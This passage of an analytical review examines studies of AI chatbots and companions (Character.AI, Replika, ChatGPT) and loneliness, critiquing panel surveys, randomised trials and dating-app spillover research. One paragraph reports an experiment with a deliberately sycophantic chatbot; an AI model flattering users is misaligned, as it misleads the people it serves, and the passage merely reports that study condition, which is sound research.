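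The evidence for selection is therefore stronger than the evidence for harm, because selection appeared on both measures of loneliness and harm on only one. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory, meaning they didn't set out to test a prediction fixed in advance. Using two measures also gave them two chances to find harm.

Some obvious alternative explanations don't fit well, such as a breakup making someone lonely and also sending them to a chatbot. According to Hedrih, the researchers asked about breakups, house moves, new relationships and new babies, and none was followed by greater chatbot use. Breakups were followed by weaker feelings of connection. Still, a questionnaire every four months could easily miss someone who talked to a chatbot every night for three weeks after a breakup and then stopped. Hedrih doesn't list falling ill or quarrelling with a close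 friend among the events.

Their definition of social use was also broad, covering advice on life decisions as well as regular conversation and companionship. In each survey, between 26% and 30% of participants reported some social use, several times the 4% of American adults who told Pew they used chatbots for companionship. Much of this use may have been a few questions about decisions such as whether to change jobs, so the results may not apply to someone who spends every evening with a Replika partner.

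The results also don't imply that loneliness and chatbot use keep driving each other up. Suppose that *e* and *s* are both 0.1. Someone whose loneliness rises by one standard deviation would then use chatbots 0.1 SD more, which would later add only 0.01 SD to their loneliness, so the effect would soon fade. Average use also stayed about the same throughout the year, which is hard to reconcile with a runaway cycle in most users, although a few people could have been caught in one.

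### Why the two measures might disagree

Dunn's explanation is that feelings change more easily than people's view of themselves. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, she describes social connection as part of a more stable self-image, which she wouldn't expect chatbots to change. A man who has always thought he had good friends won't stop thinking so after four months with an app, but he might feel more isolated during those months.

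This is plausible and fits the statistics. If hardly anyone's answers change between surveys, there is little change for chatbot use to predict. The same measure can still predict chatbot use, because people who have long felt disconnected differ from people who haven't.

The measures may also detect different losses. Suppose a woman starts discussing her marriage with a chatbot instead of her sister. She still sees her sister every week and would still say that she has people who care about her. But nobody she knows has heard about what worries her most, so she might well feel emotionally isolated. If so, the broader measure would miss a real harm.

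The result for emotional isolation could also be partly due to measurement error. Answers to a single question depend a lot on mood and on how someone reads the wording. If researchers also use that question to measure how lonely people were beforehand, they can't fully adjust for earlier loneliness, and some of it can show up as an apparent effect of chatbot use. This is the January problem again, and it is usually worse with one question than with many.

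The two results may not conflict. The effect could be about the same size on both measures but significant on only one because the other estimate is a little less precise. Social use of chatbots might make people feel slightly more cut off over several months, but this finding is not yet firm enough to rely on.

Hedrih reports that Folk and Dunn suspect that easy but shallow conversations with AI crowd out better ones with humans. Their data can't test this because neither measure counted hours spent with other people.

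### A year with Character.AI

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users between September 2024 and September 2025, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year after they first took part. They measured how intensively people used chatbots, whether they used them for companionship, and how much they confided in them. To measure well-being, they used the same six questions as the Stanford survey, including one on loneliness.

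Heavy users tended to remain heavy users and to confide more in their chatbots over time. Someone whose use was one standard deviation (SD) more intense at the start scored 0.32 SD higher on companionship use a year later, and 0.28 SD higher on self-disclosure, after adjustment for their initial scores on both. People who named companionship as their main purpose also became more intensive users. So people partly drift into using chatbots for companionship, which complicates the idea that lonely people simply choose to.

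The researchers then looked at how each kind of engagement at follow-up related to time with others and to well-being. The table gives the coefficients in standard deviations. The well-being figures are adjusted for well-being at the start.

| Engagement at follow-up | In-person time | Well-being | Well-being, also adjusted for in-person time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity of use | −0.17 | −0.08 | −0.06 |
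| Companionship, from users' descriptions | −0.14 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Self-disclosure | −0.15 | −0.07 | −0.05 |

More engaged users spent less time with people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being, with a coefficient of about 0.15. The indirect link from engagement to well-being through in-person time is the product of the coefficients for these two relationships, about −0.02. This is tiny, equivalent to about a fifth of a point on the UCLA scale.

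According to the paper's abstract, lower in-person interaction mainly explains the links between engagement and well-being, but the table doesn't support "mainly". Adjusting for in-person time reduced the coefficient for intensity only from −0.08 to −0.06. The coefficient was no longer statistically significant, but that doesn't mean in-person time explains the association. It accounts for only roughly 30% of the association on each measure.

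#### The order of events

A more basic problem is that the researchers measured engagement, in-person time and well-being in the same follow-up survey. They interpret the results as a sequence in which people use companions more, then see others less, then feel worse, but their model assumes this order and the data can't confirm it. Suppose a man's two closest friends moved away in the spring, and by the follow-up he was seeing fewer people, feeling worse and talking to Character.AI more. His answers would fit the researchers' model even though the loss of his friends came first. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* makes the same general point about studies that measure everything at once.

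The researchers asked about in-person time only at follow-up, in one question about the previous week. They could have narrowed the possibilities by asking about it in the first survey too. They had the data to test whether unhappy users went on to use Character.AI more, but their well-being models included only the path from engagement to well-being. Their study, unlike Folk and Dunn's, can't compare the two directions.

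Engagement at the start came before well-being at follow-up, but the two had no significant direct link (−0.03 or −0.04) once the researchers accounted for later engagement. This test is demanding because it excludes any harm that builds up as people keep using the app. Including the indirect link brings the total to about −0.05 or −0.06. So people who were one standard deviation more engaged at the start ended the year about a twentieth of a standard deviation worse off than their earlier well-being would predict.

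Zhang and colleagues also checked whether timing mattered by simulating people's chatbot use between the two surveys as different mixtures of their starting and final use. The link with well-being stayed negative in every mixture, but it weakened as they gave starting use more weight. This would happen if unhappiness and heavy use simply went together at the follow-up, but also if recent use did more harm than use a year earlier, so the check doesn't show which explanation is right.

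#### The missing users

Of the original participants, 62.9% didn't return. Most had left Prolific, the recruitment website, so the researchers couldn't contact them. Those who returned were less happy at the start and used chatbots less intensively than those who didn't. They were also more likely to be single (51.9%, compared with 40.6% of the original sample).

So happy heavy users were the most likely to drop out, and their absence would make heavy use look worse than it is. Among the users who returned, those who most resembled the dropouts also spent more time with others in person. The dropouts may therefore have included many people who used Character.AI and also had busy social lives.

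The researchers applied a standard correction that estimates each person's chance of returning and adjusts for it. This can account for differences they measured, but only partly for those they didn't. The raw averages in the two surveys are uncorrected, and the first includes all the happier people who later dropped out. Comparing average life satisfaction in the first survey (4.99 out of 7) with that in the second (4.41) therefore exaggerates any decline.

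Another 108 people had stopped using chatbots by the follow-up, and the researchers counted their engagement as zero. Leaving them out made little difference to the link between engagement and in-person time, which ranged from −0.11 to −0.16. The association seems real enough among people who kept using chatbots, but its cause is unknown.

### Chinese students over one semester

Hu (2026), in *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, surveyed students at four Chinese colleges three times, about eight weeks apart, and analysed the 1,200 who completed all three surveys. Hu asked how supported students felt by AI tools, for instance whether they felt cared for while using them. The survey didn't ask how much they used the tools, so a student who talked to Doubao for hours but found it unhelpful would score low.

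Students who felt more supported by AI in the second survey were less lonely in the third, by 0.17 SD, or just under one point on a scale from 8 to 32. Between the first and second surveys, the link pointed the same way but was only 0.04 SD and not significant. Hu didn't test whether the link differed between the two intervals.

But students who felt more supported by AI also became more anxious about social situations, by 0.16 SD in both intervals, and more anxious students later became lonelier. This indirect path added 0.04 SD to loneliness, much less than the direct link subtracted in the second interval. The pattern fits the worry that people lose social skills when they practise on machines, but it fits selection equally well, since anxious students may value a listener who can't embarrass them, as Hu acknowledges.

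The results also favour the rich-get-richer effect. Among students with strong support from family and friends, feeling supported by AI was associated with clearly lower loneliness later (−0.29). Among those with weak support, the association was almost zero (−0.02). These students were not harmed, but they did not benefit either, which is the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found among older people in Guangzhou.

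Hu tried to separate students' usual levels from changes within each student, but the model did not produce a stable answer. The results could therefore come from lasting differences between students, like those between the two women in January. Hu also recruited whole classes without recording which students were in which class, so the results are probably less certain than reported. Oddly, average depression symptoms fell between the first and last surveys, while the share of students above the usual cutoff rose from 69.5% to 72.9%. These findings need to be replicated before anyone relies heavily on them.

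### Motives

In an older panel study, *AI Technology panic*, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents in the spring and autumn of 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence didn't predict later anxiety or depression. Wanting company from AI and wanting to escape from problems helped explain the link, but wanting entertainment or information did not. The researchers concluded that excessive panic about AI dependence was unnecessary. At the time, though, "AI" often meant a voice assistant such as Siri or Xiaoai, which few teenagers would have confided in.

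In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) contacted 114 adults a year after a five-week experiment and measured problematic use, meaning use that people struggle to control and that interferes with the rest of their lives. Loneliness at the start of the experiment didn't reliably predict problematic use, and neither did mental health, impulsivity or how much people had used AI. Age was the only personal characteristic they tested that did.

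People's reasons for using AI predicted problems better. Those with stronger motives of any kind, including practical ones, reported more problematic use a year later, mainly if they had come to use AI to manage their feelings or work through difficulties. Someone who starts using AI for spreadsheets and later discusses his divorce with it would fit this pattern even if he wasn't lonely when he started.

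That is only weak evidence against the simplest account of selection. A study of 114 people is more likely than not to miss a correlation smaller than about 0.18, and Folk and Dunn's results suggest that loneliness leads some people to chatbots. Suh and colleagues also measured problematic use only at the end, so some participants' use may already have been problematic when they described their motives.

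### What a gap of months can hide

The time between surveys limits what a panel study can detect. *The Dynamic and Reciprocal Relationship Between Problematic Internet Use and Loneliness* (2026) followed 753 Finnish adults through six surveys and compared each person with their own usual level. When people's internet use was more problematic than usual, they were also lonelier than usual, and the researchers estimated strong effects in both directions within the same survey. But six or 12 months later, neither predicted the other.

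AI companions could work the same way. If a week of heavy use makes someone lonelier for two weeks, surveys four months apart will mostly miss it, and surveys a year apart almost certainly will. Finding no delayed effect therefore isn't evidence that companions are harmless. It also doesn't rule out a benefit, since De Freitas and colleagues found relief that seemed to fade within a day.

The panel studies rule out either explanation on its own. People who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, so harm from companions can't be the whole explanation. Nor can differences in well-being at the start, because Character.AI's heavier users did slightly worse than others who had started out equally happy. Large average effects over a year also look unlikely in either direction, although big gains for some users could be offsetting big losses for others.

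Repeated surveys can't rule out a cause that changes between them, such as a man's friends moving away. Comparing him with his own past doesn't help, because his loneliness and his chatbot use both rose. More frequent surveys would leave less time for such events to go unnoticed, but wouldn't eliminate the problem. Random assignment does, because chance rather than loneliness then determines who uses AI. Zhao and colleagues used this method when they paid people to give up AI.

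## What randomised experiments show about giving people AI or taking it away

A randomised experiment measures only the effect of what was randomly assigned. Most experiments on AI and loneliness randomly assigned people to different chatbots, or to spend a few minutes a day either with a chatbot or on something else. Zhao and colleagues' experiment took people who already used ChatGPT every day and randomly assigned how long they had to go without it. The results look inconsistent at first. Giving people a chatbot for a few weeks has mostly left them about as lonely as before, while taking AI away seems to have made people slightly less lonely.

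### Four weeks with ChatGPT

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI gave 981 people ChatGPT for four weeks and collected more than 300,000 messages. They randomly assigned people to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more engaging one, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. Neither the format nor the topic significantly affected loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. But everyone used ChatGPT, so the experiment can't show whether they would have been less lonely without it.

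People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever version they had. This doesn't show that heavier use caused the worse outcomes, because the experiment didn't randomly assign how long people talked to the chatbot. If a woman's flatmate moves out in the second week, for example, living alone may make her both lonelier and more likely to talk to the chatbot.

To find the effect of heavy use, the researchers would have had to randomise how long people used the AI. They could have asked half the participants to talk to it for five minutes a day and half for 40, then compared the two groups, including anyone who didn't follow the instructions.

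Other experiments give reasons to doubt that heavy use caused the loneliness. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, compared correlations with experimental estimates from the same data and found that the correlations were wrong in unpredictable directions. If long hours with AI made people lonely, the heaviest users should also gain most from stopping. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, they gained no more than anyone else, though most of them used AI mainly for work.

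### Ten minutes a day with Replika

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, compared using a companion chatbot with using no chatbot. They randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants sent time-stamped screenshots as proof. The 155 who finished did their task on 6.6 days a week on average, so the results can't be explained by people ignoring the app.

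The groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness at any point. They also didn't differ significantly in "social health", an 18-item measure of things like belonging to a community and being happy with one's social activities.

With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, though, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.45 SD or more, which is four or five points on the UCLA scale. It had about a one in ten chance of detecting a 0.10 SD change in loneliness from Replika. The experiment therefore provides decent evidence against large effects over three weeks, but almost none about small effects.

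The design also left out most of the displacement that critics worry about, because both groups gave up the same ten minutes to a solitary task on a screen. If Replika took the place of a call to a friend, the word puzzle would have done so too, and the comparison would not show the loss. The experiment tested only whether Replika is better or worse for people than a word puzzle.

The Replika users did want company more at first. After one week, they averaged 1.95 on a five-point scale of wanting company, support or someone to talk to "right now", compared with 1.46 for the word-game players. The gap was about the same after two weeks and had disappeared after three. This doesn't fit well with the theory that companions satisfy a desire for company that would otherwise lead people to see friends. But wanting support right now can also be a sign of feeling worse, and the researchers didn't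 count how many people the Replika users went on to see.

Guingrich and Graziano put more weight on another pattern. People who wanted company more at the start tended to see Replika as more humanlike (a correlation of 0.40), and those who saw it as more humanlike reported that it had affected their relationships more (0.52). The researchers say this may be cause for concern. Yet the people who found Replika most humanlike mostly thought it had helped their relationships, and their scores for social health showed no such link. Word-game players who credited the games with something like a mind also reported larger effects on their relationships, though this correlation was weaker (0.33). Some people may give high ratings to whatever a researcher asks about, so surveys in which users describe how a companion changed their lives should be read with caution.

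### A stranger, a chatbot or a diary

In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Li (2025) compared texting a person with texting a chatbot. Li ran the experiment with Elizabeth Dunn and others, who published it in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* in 2026. The participants were 296 students in their first semester at university. Every day for two weeks, some texted another first-year student whom the researchers had picked at random, some chatted with Sam, a chatbot instructed to listen, validate feelings and check in as a caring friend would, and the rest wrote a single sentence about their day.

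According to the University of British Columbia, only the students who texted a person became less lonely on the UCLA scale. Those who used the chatbot Sam ended up about as lonely as those who wrote in a diary. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) reports that loneliness fell by about 9% with a human partner and 2% with Sam.

Sam put students in a less negative mood than the diary did. That fits De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, which measured loneliness straight after a chat, and Li told 404 Media that people feel better at that point. In her experiment, the better moods had led to no lasting benefit by day 15.

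Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of warmth doesn't explain why it did worse. Li's explanation is that students had little chance to support Sam in return. They offered much more support to a fellow student than to Sam, and looking after someone may be part of what makes people feel that they matter. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. A test would need something like a chatbot that describes problems students could help with.

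A more ordinary explanation is that the human partner was a potential friend. Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that the pairs met briefly in person before texting and that a third of participants with human partners swapped contact details at the end. A fellow student can save you a seat in a lecture or take you to a party. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* adds that it's unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. If it didn't, Sam was a poorer companion than Replika, which remembers them.

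The finding that the chatbot was no better than a diary is also weaker than it sounds. With about 100 students in each group, the study could reliably detect a difference of about 0.4 SD, but not a smaller one. Few of the students were very lonely at the start, so there was little loneliness for Sam to relieve.

The experiment gives a rough value for the break-even point in the displacement model, in which a companion does net harm if the diversion ratio exceeds *r* (the relief per hour with AI) divided by *v* (the relief per hour with people). Both groups exchanged about eight to ten messages a day, so the falls of 2% with AI and 9% with people are roughly comparable, and *r* divided by *v* is about 0.22. If keeping a diary would have produced the same 2% fall, *r* is zero, and a companion that displaces any human contact leaves its user lonelier in the long run. But most people's alternative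 to an app is not a friendly classmate assigned by researchers. For someone whose other contacts are less rewarding than that, *v* would be lower and the break-even point higher.

### Whether an added chatbot reduced human contact

In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week experiment, a sycophantic chatbot didn't reduce the time people spent with others, compared with a neutral one. A group with no AI could have shown whether discussing personal problems with any chatbot reduces human contact, but it answered only the first and last surveys, so it can't be compared with the other groups on weekly reports of time with others.

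The sycophantic chatbot's effects on the experiment's main outcomes, such as whom people would turn to for advice, were no stronger among participants with weaker social ties. This is some evidence against the idea that isolated people suffer most, but all participants followed a schedule of 12 conversations. Outside an experiment, isolated people might have many more.

In some experiments, giving people AI did change how lonely they were. The French adults in Fréget, Reshef and Senik's study became lonelier, while the lonely Chinese students who used Replika became less lonely. Perhaps a companion helps people who are short of company but wastes other people's time. Two studies in different countries, with different chatbots, are too few to establish that.

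### Paying people to stop

In all of these experiments, researchers gave people some AI to use and looked for a change. In a deactivation experiment, researchers instead recruit people who already use a technology, pay a random selection of them to stop, and compare them with users who carry on. This measures the effect of the technology as people use it, at the times and for the purposes they chose.

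An experiment with Facebook showed that taking a technology away from people is a practical way to study it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid users to leave Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. According to Stanford Magazine, the participants had been spending at least 15 minutes a day on it. Those who left watched more television alone, but also spent more time with family and friends and reported higher well-being. Many found they could do without Facebook, and average use stayed lower after the payments ended.

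Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues ran a far larger version of the experiment before the 2020 election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Six weeks away from the platform improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD for Facebook users and 0.041 SD for Instagram users. The Instagram result was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for the many other outcomes they had tested.

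In that experiment the controls had to stop too, but only for the first week. They received $25, while the others received $150 for all six weeks. The short break is meant to give everyone the same experience of signing up for a study about quitting, so that controls don't lose interest and drop out, or answer differently because they know they are the controls. The drawback is that it makes the two groups more alike.

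The 2020 experiment also showed how misleading people's accounts of their own time can be. In 2018 the researchers had asked participants what they did with the hours they saved, but in 2020 they tracked the phones of those who agreed. Most of the time freed from Facebook and all of the time freed from Instagram went to other apps. The pandemic may explain part of the contrast, since there was less to go out for that autumn. Even so, when people who have just given up an app report seeing more of their friends, it would be good to check their reports against other data.

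### Two weeks without AI assistants

Zhao and colleagues applied this design to AI between May and July 2026. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. They randomly assigned 306 of them to stop for 14 days and 319 to stop for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. It couldn't detect the use of other companies' apps on a phone, so the researchers relied on participants to report that themselves.

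The table shows how people who stopped for two weeks changed, relative to those who stopped for a day.

| Outcome | Effect (SD) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 | Yes |
| Feeling of social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | Narrowly not |
| Time socialising, from daily reports | +0.13 | No |
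| Time working, from daily reports | −0.05 | No |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break | −0.16 | Yes |

The average increase in time spent socialising from stopping AI use wasn't significant, although the paper's abstract reports a significant increase. The gap between the groups did widen significantly as the days went by, as one would expect if people needed a while to fill the time they had spent using AI.

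Mood and general well-being didn't change. This is the reverse of the result with Sam, where students' mood improved but they were no less lonely. The contrast suggests that loneliness and mood questionnaires measure different things, and that a companion's users could honestly report feeling better even though their social lives didn't change.

The main loneliness result is statistically fragile. The researchers preregistered two predictions, one about loneliness and one about emotional state, but didn't adjust for testing both. With that adjustment, the fall in loneliness during the break would have narrowly missed significance, though the fall at the follow-up would still have been significant.

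The estimated benefit of stopping also grew, from 0.10 SD during the break to 0.16 SD afterwards, when people were free to use AI again. This is also odd, because the benefit should have shrunk if AI use was making them lonely. People who had stopped for two weeks said that they were still using AI less than the controls, but the ChatGPT records that 326 participants shared showed no significant difference. Perhaps people had got back into the habit of calling a sister or having lunch with colleagues, and kept it up. Or the benefit may not have grown at all, since the plausible ranges implied by the estimates, about 0.01 to 0.19 SD during the break and 0.03 to 0.30 SD afterwards, overlap considerably.

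#### Dropouts and bonuses

At the end of the 14 days, 85.9% of the people who had to stop using AI were still answering the main surveys, compared with 74.3% of the controls. The controls took a short break partly to prevent this kind of gap, but it didn't work well enough. If the controls who left were sociable people whose loneliness was falling anyway, those who remained would look lonelier than the full group, and giving up AI would look more helpful than it was. If the lonelier controls left instead, the error would go in the opposite direction.

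If the control group had kept participants at the same rate as the other groups, about one in seven of its remaining members would have been someone who actually dropped out. To account for the whole effect of 0.10 SD, these missing people's loneliness would have had to improve by about 0.7 SD more than that of the controls who stayed, which is unlikely. But a difference of less than 0.1 SD would have been enough to make the result non-significant. The researchers used standard corrections for dropouts and got similar estimates with more than one method, but no correction can adjust for differences that weren't measured.

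The bonuses may be one reason for the uneven dropout. Both groups earned money for staying off AI at a rate of $40 a week, so the people who stopped for two weeks earned $80 and the controls earned $5.71. Money can also affect answers directly, since someone who has just earned $80 through willpower may feel pleased with life in general. But that feeling should also have lifted mood, which didn't change.

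A subtler problem is that people knew what they had given up. Someone who stops using AI for two weeks and has to report every day how many people she talked to can guess what the researchers are looking for. The controls answered the same daily questions but had much less reason to connect them with AI. If guessing the study's purpose prompted people to phone a friend, the increase in contact would be real, but people who stopped using AI outside a study might not do the same.

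The estimate could also be too low, because only 81% of those who were assigned to stop for two weeks and finished the study complied fully. If the rest got no benefit from their partial break, the effect of stopping completely would be nearer 0.12 SD. OpenAI helped to pay the participants but had no say in the design or analysis, and the result is unfavourable to ChatGPT.

#### Help with work instead of company

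The experiment's biggest limitation as evidence about companions is that 84.4% of participants rated productivity as their top use of ChatGPT. It therefore tests displacement through everyday help rather than companionship, and it can't show what would happen to someone who gave up a Replika partner.

Even the everyday-help explanation has little support. Only about 20 people (7.7% of responses) mentioned turning to people instead of AI when describing how their social lives had changed during the break. If each of them had become less lonely by a full standard deviation and nobody else had changed, average loneliness would have fallen by less than 0.08 SD. So either many more people turned to others without mentioning it, which is possible because the question didn't ask about it, or something else reduced loneliness.

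The responses include some possible explanations, with 18.8% of people describing seeking out more interaction generally and 9.2% mentioning more free time or fewer distractions. The largest group (42.3%) reported little or no change, while 41.5% described an improvement. Zhao and colleagues also estimated how much of the fall in loneliness came through changes in people's social lives a week into the break. More time socialising was linked to a fall of 0.025 SD, and greater satisfaction with it to a fall of 0.054 SD. However, people weren't randomly assigned to socialise more, so these estimates have the same weakness as Fang and colleagues' comparison of heavy and light users.

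### Why adding AI and removing it can give different answers

Giving people AI and taking it away don't have to have equal and opposite effects, so the experiments that added a chatbot and the one that took AI away could all be right.

The experiments changed different things by different amounts. Guingrich and Graziano added ten minutes of conversation to an otherwise unchanged day. Zhao and colleagues took away AI help with recipes, emails and shopping, as well as late-night chats, all at once. A null result for the ten minutes would be weak evidence about the effects of those other uses.

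The two kinds of experiment also study different people. Someone paid to try Replika may never have wanted a companion, while someone who has used ChatGPT daily for two years has built habits around it. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, people gained about 0.11 SD more from stopping for each standard deviation increase in the age of their account. The researchers suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time. Early adopters may also differ from later ones in other ways, since the experiment didn't randomise when people signed up.

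The most important reason is that friendships change slowly. How lonely someone is depends both on how they spend their evenings now and on which friendships they kept up in the past, and a short experiment can change only the first. Suppose a man has spent most evenings with an AI companion for two years and has let his friends drift away. If researchers take the companion away for two weeks, he has neither the companion nor the friends, and he'll probably be lonelier. The companion would then appear to be good for him, even if it was the reason he lost his friends. An experiment that gave him the companion for three weeks would have missed the harm too, because friendships take longer than that to lapse. Short experiments of both kinds could therefore make heavily used companions look better for people than they are.

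A short break can also make giving up AI look better than it is. Because two weeks without AI is new and temporary, people may put more effort into their social lives than they would keep up for a year. Nobody knows how these errors balance out, and the answer is probably different for a student in a busy dormitory than for a widower.

### The missing trial

No published experiment has randomly assigned some people who already rely on an AI companion to stop or cut down for several months, then recorded how much they saw other people. Zhang and colleagues followed companion users for a year but did not randomly assign them. Zhao and colleagues ran a randomised experiment, but it lasted only two weeks and most participants wanted help at work. The few small trials of robots and other AI agents for older people are more relevant in some ways, because the participants may have little company.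 However, *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* reports that these trials' results for loneliness differed far more than chance would explain.

Randomised trials of AI can run for months. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support*, ran a 12-week trial with 977 students and followed them up three months later. Students who used an AI for psychological support had larger gains in well-being, and larger falls in anxiety, than those in group therapy or on a waiting list. But the researchers assigned the AI as a treatment with a purpose and an end, which is different from a companion that someone has chosen for company and means to keep.

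Recruiting enough people is a harder problem. To reliably detect an effect of 0.10 SD from a single comparison at the end, a trial needs about 3,100 people, or perhaps half that if it adjusts for their scores at the start. If about 5% of adults use AI specifically for company, finding 3,100 of them means screening more than 60,000 adults. The Facebook and Instagram researchers recruited enough people because Meta put the invitations at the top of users' news feeds. A company that makes AI companions could do something similar, but it might be reluctant to help test whether its product makes people lonely.

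The users who matter most to this question might also refuse to take part. Zhao and colleagues could include only users who would stop for $40 a week, and someone who thinks of Replika as a husband won't. Some users shouldn't take part at all, because stopping could put them at risk. A few students in Maples and colleagues' survey credited Replika with keeping them alive, and no ethics board would let researchers randomly assign them to lose it. Researchers could randomise a daily limit instead of a ban, or recruit lonely people who haven't tried a companion and randomly give half of them one for a year. Each design would answer a slightly different question, but if researchers also recorded the hours participants spent with other people, either would give the first direct estimate of the diversion ratio.

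Even that trial would not show what happens when many people change their habits together, because everyone around the few participants would carry on as before. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues warn that quitting Facebook on your own may not have the same effect as quitting along with many other users. A woman who gives up AI for a year can start asking her colleagues for advice again, but they will still take their own questions to ChatGPT.

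## What dating apps show about effects on a whole society

Social contact takes at least two people, so anyone who withdraws also leaves others with less company. Suppose that 20 people in a village of 100 start using AI companions and go out 10% less. The other 80 go out as often as before, but their social contact falls by about 2% because some of the people they used to run into are now at home. The users' contact falls by about 12%, because they go out less and run into fewer of the other users when they do. A researcher who compared the two groups would find a difference of about 10%. Since a fifth of the village uses companions, the researcher would estimate that the village's social contact fell by 2%, when it actually fell by about 4%.

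Economists call these effects on other people spillovers, and their size depends on how those people respond. If the 80 non-users see more of each other instead, the village loses less than 4%. If the pub quiz closes because too few people turn up, the village loses more. A trial with a few hundred participants scattered across a country can't measure either response, so researchers have to compare whole communities. Nobody appears to have done this for AI companions. The closest precedent is dating apps, which changed how people meet within a few years. Economists have studied their effects across colleges and counties.

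### Tinder's launch on American campuses

In *The Impact of Dating Apps on Young Adults*, Büyükeren, Makarin and Xiong (2026) made use of the way Tinder recruited its first users. The company promoted the app through fraternities and sororities, the private men's and women's social clubs at many American universities. One executive toured the country persuading women at sorority meetings to install Tinder, then visited the matching fraternity, where the men opened the app and saw women they knew. At Tufts University in 2013, Tinder's campus representative estimated that 80% of club members used it, compared with 40% of all undergraduates.

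The researchers analysed about 1.1 million responses to a health survey of students at some 500 colleges between 2008 and 2019. Tinder reached Android phones in the summer of 2013, and the researchers compared how club members' answers changed after that with how other students' answers changed at the same colleges. This is the same difference-in-differences method as in the Aalto study. Sexual activity followed parallel trends in the two groups before the launch and diverged afterwards.

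| Outcome | Average for all students | Change among club members, relative to others |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual partners in the past year | 1.5 | +0.22 |
| Had sex in the past year | 67% | +3.1 points |
| In a relationship | 47% | +0.4 points (not significant) |
| Living with a partner | 11% | −0.3 points (not significant) |
| Recently felt very lonely | 39% | −1.0 point |
| Sexually assaulted in the past year | 8.7% | +1.9 points |
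| Chlamydia in the past year | 1.3% | +0.6 points |

Club members had more sex and more partners, but they were no more likely to be in a relationship, and those in relationships reported about as many problems as before. The researchers think this is because an app makes it easy to look for the next person, so people try more partners without settling down any sooner.

Overall mental health improved slightly, by 0.03 standard deviations, and more consistently among women. The improvement didn't seem to come from having more sex, because it remained when the researchers adjusted for sexual activity. They suspect that attention from matches improved students' self-image. Despite the average improvement, a minority of students suffered serious harm. The rise in sexual assault amounts to about one extra victim for every 50 club members, and the mental health gains were mainly among students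 who hadn't been assaulted.

Outcomes also became more unequal. The share of club members with more than eight partners rose by 0.6 percentage points, about a third of the average for all students, while the share with any partner rose by only about a twentieth of the average. The increases were larger among men. The pseudonymous blogger nuancepill objects in *No, this study didn't show Tinder led to Chad harems* that most of the differences between men and women are within the margin of error. The blogger adds that in an earlier version of the paper, even the men whom the researchers expected to have the fewest partners gained some. So people with many partners gained the most, but those with few didn't end up with fewer. Critics of AI companions, by contrast, fear that isolated people will end up worse off than before.

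The blogger also points out, fairly, that the effects are small, at 0.07 to 0.08 standard deviations for sexual activity. But many students in the comparison group used Tinder too, which makes the app's effect look smaller. Büyükeren and colleagues estimate that using Tinder raised the number of partners by 0.19 standard deviations and improved mental health by 0.08. Those estimates depend on the one representative's guess about Tufts.

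### Students outside the clubs

If Tinder had made non-members lonelier, club members would have looked less lonely by comparison, even if nothing had changed for them. To check for this, the researchers gradually dropped non-members at colleges where the clubs were popular, and the results hardly changed. By the end, the comparison group came only from colleges where about 2% of students were members, so there were few members to affect anyone else.

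They also compared whole colleges, which is closer to what research on AI companions needs. After the launch, non-members at colleges with many club members had more sexual partners and were more likely to live with a partner than before, relative to non-members elsewhere. Their mental health didn't clearly change, though this estimate is imprecise.

At an average college, the spillover gave each non-member about 0.02 extra partners, a tenth of the effect on members. But non-members outnumbered members by about nine to one, so together they account for roughly half of the total increase. The blogger's estimate that Tinder added only 0.02 partners per student across all colleges leaves out this half. In the village, too, each non-user lost little, but their combined losses were a large part of the total.

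The study doesn't show what happened to students who never used Tinder, because many non-members also downloaded it. Neither comparison would detect a change that reached every campus at once, for example if Tinder made it seem odd to ask out a classmate in person. The researchers also didn't measure how much time students spent with friends, so the results are only indirect evidence about isolation.

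### Marriage and divorce

*What Happens When Dating Goes Online?* (Ershov, Fong and Yildirim, 2026) compared American counties from 2002 to 2013 for dating websites and from 2017 to 2023 for mobile apps, leaving out the two main pandemic years. A 1% increase in website use led to 0.50% more divorces a year later and no change in marriages. A 1% increase in app use led to 0.40% fewer marriages and 0.33% fewer divorces.

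Counties with many single people tend to have both more app users and fewer weddings, so simply comparing counties would be misleading. The researchers used only the part of each county's app use that they could predict from app use in counties 20 to 100 kilometres away. When an app catches on in a nearby city, people in the county have more profiles to look at and use it more. The method assumes that app use nearby affects local marriages only in this way.

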